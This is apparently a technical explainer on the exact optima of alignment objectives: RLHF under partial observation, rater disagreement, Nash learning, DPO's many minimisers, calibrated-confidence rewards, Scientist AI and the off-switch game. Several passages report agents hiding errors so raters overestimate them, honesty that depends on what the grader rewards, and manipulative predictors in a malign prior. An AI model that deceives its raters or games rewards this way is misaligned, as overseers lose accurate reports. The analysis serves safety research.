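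Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, though they call this unrealistic. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always hid its errors would set $q$ to 1, and the 4.5 in the table would fall to the true value of 3.

Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their theorem's conditions involve only returns and rater errors, not intent, so a lookup table could meet them. Raters can overestimate even the truly best policy, so overestimation alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

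*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers some evidence on the separate question of whether real models try to please their grader. Its experiments gave models the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. Early in reinforcement learning, the belief made little difference to how often the model broke a promise or falsified a log, but late in training it made a much larger difference. This suggests that the later model's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward, which is a stronger claim than the theorem's.

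### Can a better model of the rater fix this?

If the developer knows what raters believe, the reward model can take those beliefs into account. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, this produced the truly best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. The method can still fail because more than one reward may fit the feedback. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters' comparisons determine only a weighted average of the rewards for those two outcomes. A reward that greatly overvalues installing with errors suppressed fits the feedback equally well.

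*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes giving the reward model only what the raters saw while it learns from their comparisons, so that its input matches theirs. But if training then scores the policy on the same partial view, the optimum does not change, because $G_{\text{obs}}$ depends only on the observation. The optimum would improve only if the reward model were applied to full records and generalised correctly to them.

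Showing raters the full record would close the gap the theorem depends on but would not remove every misjudgement. *RLHS* (2025) deals with raters who mispredict the later consequences of an answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

### Raters who disagree

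Suppose that 70% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 5. B's average utility is 1.5, about twice A's 0.7. The majority picks A with probability 0.731 and the minority with probability 0.007, so A wins

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 \approx 51\%$$

of the comparisons. The reward model reproduces this exactly by scoring A higher than B by 0.055. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimum gives A 63% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.01. Tilting by average utility would instead have given B 99.97% of the time at β = 0.1.

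The feedback averages the raters' choices, not their utilities, so once a rater is certain to choose one option, a stronger preference for it doesn't change the feedback. If the minority valued B at 500 instead of 5, A would still win 51% of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify the general rule. With $m$ possible answers, the Borda count of answer $a$, named after a voting method, is its average win rate:

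$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} P(a \succ b).$$

Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the learned reward ranks answers exactly by Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons between uniformly chosen pairs and a reward model that can represent any function.

An answer's rank therefore depends on which other answers are in the comparisons. Suppose that 60% of raters value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while 40% value A at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 0.1, and that everyone always picks the answer they value more. A has by far the highest average utility and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, the model would rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related weakness that alignment inherits from voting theory, vulnerability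 to clones (near-copies of an option).

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the ranking does match average utility. Roughly, the raters' deviations from the average must be independent between answers and have the same distribution for each. The 70/30 example violates the second condition because opinions of B vary much more than opinions of A. No method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think average utility is always the right target, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

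The same averaging occurs when raters judge by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, while one trained on all the data did so for 25.1%. On prompts where the harmful answer scores higher, the exact optimum would be more likely than the reference policy to choose it over the safe one.

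They address this by predicting a distribution of utilities for each answer, which will be wide where the criteria conflict, and scoring the answer by a low percentile of that distribution. Using the first percentile cut the failures to 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a reward model. They train a preference model to estimate $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and look for a policy that does well against every other policy:

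$$\pi_{\text{N}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if both players pay a KL penalty. Each player's policy must then be the best reply to itself, and the earlier formula for the reward-tilted policy gives

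$$\pi_{\text{N}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_{\text{N}})}{\beta}\right).$$

The reward is now the answer's win rate against the policy itself. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives A. If preferences form a cycle, it gives a mixture of answers. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences favour $y_2$ over $y_1$, $y_1$ over $y_3$ and $y_3$ over $y_2$, each by about two to one. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. Maximising a fitted reward would always give $y_1$, and a slight change in the group sizes could switch the choice to $y_2$.

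Nash learning doesn't fix the 70/30 example, because A still wins most comparisons with B. It also doesn't help when raters see only part of the record, because the preference model still learns from the misled raters' choices.

### How much average utility can disagreement cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* quantifies the loss. In its model, raters have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with their utilities multiplied by a constant $s$. This constant sets how strongly differences in utility affect raters' choices. The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations of raters. If there is a KL limit, the best achievable policy must also satisfy it.

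The bounds depend on

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}},$$

which is close to $s/2$ when $s$ is large. The table gives them for unlimited comparisons, with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) standing for the usual method of fitting a reward and maximising it.

| | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |
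| Nash learning | exactly $D$ | exactly $D$ |
| RLHF | above $D$, at most $D^2$ | can grow exponentially with $s$ |

If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6. Nash learning then loses at most a factor of 2.34, while the bound for RLHF without a KL limit is 5.5. The 70/30 example fits the model with $s$ = 5 if its utilities are divided by 5. Always giving A then loses a factor of 2.14, not far below the worst case of 2.53 for Nash learning at this $s$.

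The exponential loss arises when the comparisons mostly involve an answer that the policy can't give. Suppose $s$ = 10, and two raters in 10,000 value answer $b$ at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but because of the minority, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does. If almost all comparisons include $c$, the reward model scores $b$ above $a$, although $a$ has 500 times the average utility. This does no harm if the policy can give $c$. But if the reference policy almost never gives $c$, a KL limit can leave only $a$ and $b$ available, and RLHF then chooses $b$. At $s$ = 4.6, a similar example loses a factor of about 6.

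Nash learning avoids this because a preference model can represent the direct comparison between $a$ and $b$, which $a$ wins easily. RLHF might also avoid it if the compared answers came from the reference policy, since few comparisons would then include $c$. The paper does not settle how large RLHF's distortion is in that case. It also proves that the distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. RLHF may do better than these worst cases suggest. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up, co-written by one of the original authors, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

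Even the best of these bounds guarantees little about safety. If the highest achievable average utility is 1, a distortion of 2.34 allows an average of 0.43. A policy could reach that average by giving everyone's favourite answer 43% of the time and an answer worth nothing to anyone the other 57%.

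## Which policies solve direct preference optimisation exactly?

With unlimited comparisons that link every possible answer, the only exact solution of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the reward-tilted policy, which also solves reward maximisation with a KL penalty. Real datasets often contain only one comparison per pair of answers and omit almost all possible answers. The loss then has no minimum, and a policy that nearly always gives an answer nobody rated can have as low a loss as a good policy.

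### From the tilted policy to a loss

To avoid training a separate reward model, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the tilting formula for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

The constant $\beta \ln Z$ is expensive to estimate, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Let

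$$h_\pi(y, y') = \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

be the amount by which a policy shifts the log-odds between two answers, relative to the reference policy. A rater whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model then prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta h_{\pi^*}(y, y'))$. DPO puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

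$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(y_w, y_l)}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(y_w, y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose raters compare $y$ with $y'$ many times and choose $y$ a fraction $p$ of the time. That pair's contribution to the loss is lowest exactly when $\sigma(\beta h_\pi) = p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, so at the minimum the shift $h_\pi$ is $(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta$, the same shift that tilting produces. If the comparisons link all the answers, even through chains of pairs, these shifts determine every ratio between probabilities. Since the probabilities must also sum to one, $\pi^*$ is the only policy that minimises the loss.

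The argument uses four conditions:

- comparisons link every answer that the policy could give;
- the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- each compared pair has enough comparisons to reveal the true probability of each choice;
- the policy class contains $\pi^*$.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) states the conditions similarly. It assumes that the pairs are drawn from the reference policy and that the trained policy can be any function.

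If only the Bradley-Terry condition fails, DPO still gives the same result as the usual two-stage method, RLHF, because both fit the same model to the same choices. In the earlier example where 70% of raters mildly preferred A and 30% strongly preferred B, DPO at β = 0.1 would also produce A 63% of the time. The two methods can give different results if any of the other three conditions fails.

### Answers that nobody compared

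In the earlier three-answer example, the helpful, bland and harmful answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1, and β = 0.5. Suppose raters compare only the helpful answer with the bland one. The table gives the DPO loss for four policies, first with unlimited comparisons of that pair and then with a single comparison, which the helpful answer won.

| Helpful | Bland | Harmful | Loss, unlimited comparisons | Loss, one comparison |
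|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 1% (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80.7% | 19.3% | 0.025% ($\pi^*$) | 0.663 | 0.474 |
| 8.07% | 1.93% | 90% | 0.663 | 0.474 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 99% | 1.670 | 0.012 |

With unlimited comparisons, the lowest possible loss is 0.663. A policy achieves it if the helpful answer is 4.18 times as likely as the bland one. The reward-tilted policy meets this condition, and so does a policy that gives the harmful answer 90% of the time. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe the general case in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Multiplying a minimiser's probabilities for all the compared answers by a common factor, and distributing the remaining probability over the other answers in any way, gives another minimiser.

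*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to prove that RLHF's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. The unrated answer in its example has a reference probability of zero, so a policy that is optimal under RLHF never gives it, but a policy that gives it 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. The proof that the two methods differ depends on this probability being zero. When it is positive, as it normally is in a language model, a reward model that fits the comparisons could give the unrated answer any score, and RLHF could produce the same bad policy.

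In practice, RLHF differs from DPO in giving the unrated answer a definite score before policy training begins. A developer can check that score, and the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, attributes to Song and colleagues a related theorem that training on a fixed dataset needs comparisons covering all answers, while reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage because it generates its own answers.

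### One comparison per pair

With one comparison, the observed win rate is 100%, and no finite shift matches it, so each increase in $h_\pi$ lowers the loss further towards zero. The policy in the last row of the table gives the harmful answer 99% of the time, but its loss is far lower than that of $\pi^*$ because it almost never gives the bland answer. A policy that gave the helpful answer almost every time and the bland one once in a million would have an even lower loss, 0.001. The harmful policy could reach the same loss if it gave the bland answer a hundred times less often than it already does.

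*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for datasets in which no answer appears in more than one pair. A policy approaches the lowest loss if the rejected answers' total probability goes to zero and every preferred answer keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all of the probability can go to text outside the dataset. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policy it approaches. Fisch and colleagues think their assumption is more realistic than it looks, since many datasets have one or a few labels per pair and the policy may have billions of parameters.

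An unregularised reward model has the same problem, because its best fit to a single comparison is an infinite difference in reward. In practice, though, its scores are finite, so the KL penalty limits the policy in the second stage of training, which DPO doesn't have.

### Likelihood displacement

Training may not reach a bad solution even when one exists. If a policy had a separate adjustable score for each answer, gradient descent on the single comparison would raise the helpful answer's score, lower the bland one's by the same amount and leave the harmful one's unchanged. A policy trained this way from the reference policy would end up giving the helpful answer nearly every time. But a neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so training on one pair also affects other answers.

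Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers become less likely even as the loss falls. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

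In their explanation, a model scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal state, and a DPO step moves that state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first coordinate measures disagreement. If "No" is preferred to "Never", a step of (−1, 1) changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +3. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. The subtraction cancels what the two similar answers share, and the remainder may point towards the opposite meaning.

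The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each write two answers to every request in a set of unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as better than compliance, used a reward model to break ties, and trained each model with DPO on its own answers. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

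For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The data for those prompts never compared refusing with complying, so a harmful answer was like the unrated answer in the table. The loss allowed the drop in refusals but did not require it.

Razin and colleagues' remedy suggests that the training path mattered more than the set of solutions. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal states were for the two answers, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. With fewer pairs, the loss determines fewer ratios, so it has more exact solutions, including more bad ones. Yet refusal rates rose, and by more than when the researchers kept all the data and added a term that rewards imitating the preferred answers.

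### When the policy class is too small

The fourth condition fails whenever the network can't represent $\pi^*$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest available fit to the comparisons, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The resulting policy can be worse than the reference policy even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data.

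In their example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise A only by lowering B. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, the best fit is θ = 1/β, because A's reward is 1 higher than C's. At β = 1, the policy gives A 67% of the time and the best answer, B, only 9%. Average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ would be about −0.43 and B would get 48%. RLHF with the correct reward can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, because the policy can always stay at the reference with no KL penalty.

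But RLHF also has a weakness when the reward model is too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the exact solutions of RLHF and DPO, given unlimited data, by their scores on the true KL-penalised objective.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Both reach $\pi^*$ | DPO at least as good |
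| Policy class doesn't contain $\pi^*$ | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

The top right case is plausible in practice, since developers have used reward models much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a reward model with 6 billion parameters used with a policy of 175 billion.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if a further condition holds, which is that the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer in each pair more often than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the wrong answer. If it gives the better of two answers 1% of the time and the rewards differ by 1, tilting at β = 0.5 raises that to only 6.9%. However, with unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons DPO has exactly the same optimum, so both methods share this weakness. They do differ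 when each pair has only one label, because DPO then keeps increasing the shift towards the preferred answer without limit, whether or not the proposed condition holds.

### What the remedies do to the set of solutions

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with a squared error, $(h_\pi(y_w, y_l) - 1/(2\beta))^2$. The target $1/(2\beta)$ is finite, so a single comparison no longer drives the rejected answer's probability to zero. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimum of IPO's underlying objective, in which an answer's win rate against a fixed comparison policy replaces the reward. Using the win rate limits the tilting, as in Nash learning. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the optimum as an explicit function of the preferences and the sampling strategy.

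IPO does not constrain the probabilities of unrated answers. In the example, its target shift happens to equal that of $\pi^*$, so the policy that is harmful 90% of the time has an IPO loss of zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability is from its value under the reference policy. Razin and colleagues also observed likelihood displacement with IPO.

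A fixed target causes other problems. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss can still rank a pair wrongly if the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough. At β = 0.5, odds of 2.7 to 1 are enough. Fisch and colleagues found that adding a consistent comparison can reduce the separation between two answers. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO separates A from C by two target shifts. Adding the comparison in which A beats C should increase confidence in A, but it reduces the separation to 4/3 target shifts.

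Reward distillation goes back to an explicit reward model $\hat r$, but still trains the policy without reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y') - \beta h_\pi(y, y')\big)^2\Big]$$

over pairs that need no human label. If the pairs cover every answer, the only solution is the reference policy tilted by $\hat r$. A developer can therefore include answers that nobody rated. In the example, adding pairs with the harmful answer would make it as rare as it is under $\pi^*$, provided that the reward model scored it correctly. Distillation solves the problem of too many solutions but brings back the problem of a flawed reward. When Fisch and colleagues trained on summaries with a misleading preference for short ones, distillation beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data its advantage was small: the version with several reward models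 beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

Adding a penalty or constraint also reduces the set of solutions. Fisch and colleagues' "pessimistic" DPO adds a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any answer the reference policy can produce. If the penalty covers all answers, the loss has a single finite minimum. The DPO term doesn't involve the harmful answer, so the penalty alone determines its probability, which stays at exactly 1%. The penalty prevents displacement, but also any improvement on answers outside the comparisons.

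*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the flaw in DPO as having one equation for two unknown probabilities, and adds a second equation. In its simplest form, the second equation keeps the two answers' total probability the same as under the reference policy, so the preferred answer's probability must rise and the rejected answer's must fall. In the example, the solution is 79.9% helpful, 19.1% bland and, again, 1% harmful.

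When more than one answer is unrated, this constraint fixes only their total probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from a stronger regulariser. They split the DPO loss into a term that depends on the raters' choices and one that doesn't, and apply the second to all answers instead of only the rated ones. At any optimum, every unrated answer's probability then changes by the same factor. But summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so their practical method treats the unrated answers as one combined answer. That version again controls only the total, so probability could move from a harmless unrated answer to a harmful one without changing the loss.

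The remaining option is to keep collecting comparisons on answers from the current policy, as in the algorithm that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses. If a policy gave the harmful answer 90% of the time, 18% of its pairs would compare that answer with a better one, and the harmful answer would lose most of these comparisons. Displacement towards the harmful answer therefore produces the data needed to correct it. If the policy gives every answer some probability and the other conditions hold, only $\pi^*$ can persist through unlimited rounds of data collection and training.

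However, the answers being compared have to come from the current model. Razin and colleagues' models also trained on their own answers, but those were sampled before training, when the models mostly refused. Rare answers also remain a problem, because at $\pi^*$ only about one pair in 2,000 would include the harmful answer, and a developer would need many such pairs to estimate its win rate. Nor can new samples make up for a policy class that is too small. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO, even with a specially designed way of sampling pairs, does no better than ordinary DPO and worse than RLHF. In Kim and colleagues' version, the reference policy changes every round, as in iterative GRPO, so the target is no longer the original $\pi^*$.

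## Which other training objectives have been shown to have a safe optimum?

Researchers have proved safety properties for the optima of three other kinds of objective. If the reward scores a model's stated confidence in the right way, the optimal model states the true probability that its answer is correct. If the objective scores predictions, the optimum can be an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The third kind includes two designs that give an agent a reason to accept shutdown or remove its reason to resist. Designers choose each of these objectives to obtain a particular property, whereas the optimum of reward maximisation or DPO is only as safe as the preferences behind the reward. Each proof still relies on assumptions that can fail.

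### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence $q$ that its answer is correct. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $p$ be the probability that it is correct. The Brier score is $(q-a)^2$, and lower is better. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest only at $q = p$. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

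Developers often train reasoning models on correctness alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so an optimal model always guesses, however unlikely it is to be right. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence $q$, so a model that always claims certainty can score as well as one that reports its confidence honestly.

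The Brier score alone has a different flaw. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the two rewards:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The expected value of $R$ is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For any answer, this is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected value is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. A model at the optimum therefore gives that answer and states its true probability of being correct, as Damani and colleagues show in Theorem 1.

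The same construction fails with the logarithmic score, which is also proper. The expected reward for a calibrated answer is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is negative for $p$ between 0 and about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. If the best available answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a model at the optimum deliberately gives a wrong one instead. A larger weight on correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic score is unbounded. Damani and colleagues' result extends to any bounded proper scoring rule, given enough weight on correctness.

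With unlimited computing power, the optimal model would solve a mathematics problem and state 100% confidence in its answer. A real model's computing power is limited, so $p$ has to mean the chance that its answer is correct given what the model can work out.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

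| | Accuracy, HotPotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotPotQA, the model trained on correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Training on the combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotPotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while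 the model trained on the combined reward reached 0.09 without writing such an analysis.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was correct 62% of the time and always stated 62% would have no calibration error, and its Brier score would be 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, only a little better. Calibration was also much worse on the other datasets, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. The theorem applies to the training distribution, so it doesn't rule this out.

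"Correct" here also means whatever the checker accepts, which for HotPotQA was an exact match with a stored answer. If human raters did the checking, the optimal model would give the answer they were most likely to approve, and its stated confidence would be the probability that they approve it.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

The derivative above treats $p$ as a constant, which is wrong if the prediction influences the outcome. Suppose a model publishes a probability $q$ that a bank will fail. Worried customers withdraw their money, and the bank then fails with probability $0.15 + 0.8q$. The only prediction that matches the risk it creates is 75%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.19. Predicting certain survival scores 0.15 and leaves the risk at 15%. The optimum is to predict certain failure, which scores 0.05 but raises the risk to 95% and still overstates it.

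*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when predictions influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the predictor would believe after making it. For yes-or-no questions where the influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to a prediction the predictor would still believe after making it. The paper proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. The problem does not arise for Damani and colleagues' questions because their answers are already fixed.

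### A system that only predicts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The weight of theory $T$ given data $D$ is its Bayesian posterior probability,

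$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{P(D)},$$

where $P(T)$ is the theory's prior probability.

Suppose two theories about a drug start out equally likely. Under the first, the drug never harms anyone, and under the second, it harms one patient in ten. If 20 patients take the drug without harm, the second theory's probability falls from 50% to 11%, and averaging the two theories' predictions gives the next patient a 1.1% risk. A system that used only the best-fitting theory would predict no risk. Bengio and colleagues also propose using such estimates as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when the probability of harm is too high.

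Their central claim is that a network can train on an objective whose exact optimum is the posterior, and that more computing power brings it closer to that optimum. One such objective comes from the Bayesian reading of the reward-tilted policy, where a reward of $\ln P(D \mid T)$ at β = 1 gives exactly this posterior. The data, the prior and the question determine a single correct probability, so an optimal system cannot bias its answers to pursue a goal. By contrast, optimising a flawed reward more strongly leads a system to exploit the flaw.

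The quality of the posterior depends on the prior. If the prior gives zero probability to every theory that predicts a certain danger, the posterior will too, and more computing power will only approximate that flawed posterior more accurately.

### Is perfect prediction safe?

Hubinger and Finnveden disagreed about whether prediction is outer aligned at optimum. Hubinger argued that optimal prediction would require something like Bayesian inference with a universal prior, which assigns a weight of $2^{-n}$ to each $n$-bit computer program that could have produced the data. He worried that this prior is malign.

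The argument that the universal prior is malign starts with short programs that simulate whole universes, in some of which intelligent beings could evolve. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere uses the prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output data that match the predictor's observations until a false prediction would give them influence, so no earlier observation would count against their program. The correct program has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the observations come from, so the manipulators' program might be shorter. If it were three bits shorter, it would have eight times the weight, and the manipulators would control 89% of the prediction when they made the false one. Cohen and colleagues' imitator had a similar weakness, since no past data could rule out a sudden switch in behaviour.

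Finnveden replied that such a predictor isn't optimal under Hubinger's own definition, which covers deployment as well as training. The manipulators have to make a false prediction to gain anything, and that prediction lowers their score. A model that answers every scientific question correctly can't manipulate anyone, because changing any answer would make it wrong. Finnveden therefore classed the malign prior as a failure to reach the optimum. He conceded that this makes the danger no easier to detect, because the manipulators can score perfectly on all the training and validation data.

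The disagreement is largely about which optimum the argument refers to. Finnveden's ideal predictor answers every future question correctly, whereas the exact optimum for Scientist AI is a posterior based on finite data. In the discussion of his post, Finnveden agreed that an AI would be misaligned if it predicted whatever usually follows its finite data across all possible worlds. His defence therefore doesn't apply to a Scientist AI with a universal prior, and more computing power would bring that system closer to the manipulators' predictions. This exact scenario may never arise, because nobody can run every program. A designer could also restrict the prior to safer kinds of theory, at the risk of leaving out the true one.

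Finnveden made an exception for predictions that affect what they predict. If people act on a model's forecasts, forecasts that make the world more predictable might get the lowest loss, and he noted that a world without people would be quite predictable. A model might also give a wrong answer now to get easier questions later. Finnveden argued that ordinary supervised learning discourages this, because each update penalises the wrong answer and gives no credit for the easy questions that follow. A commenter tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent, but pointed out that an outer loop that selects training settings by their overall results could reward the behaviour.

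### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait, letting the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is 4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8, or 1, on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4, or 3. The general reason is that

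$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0),$$

with strict inequality whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. Waiting is then the only optimal choice. This is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1.

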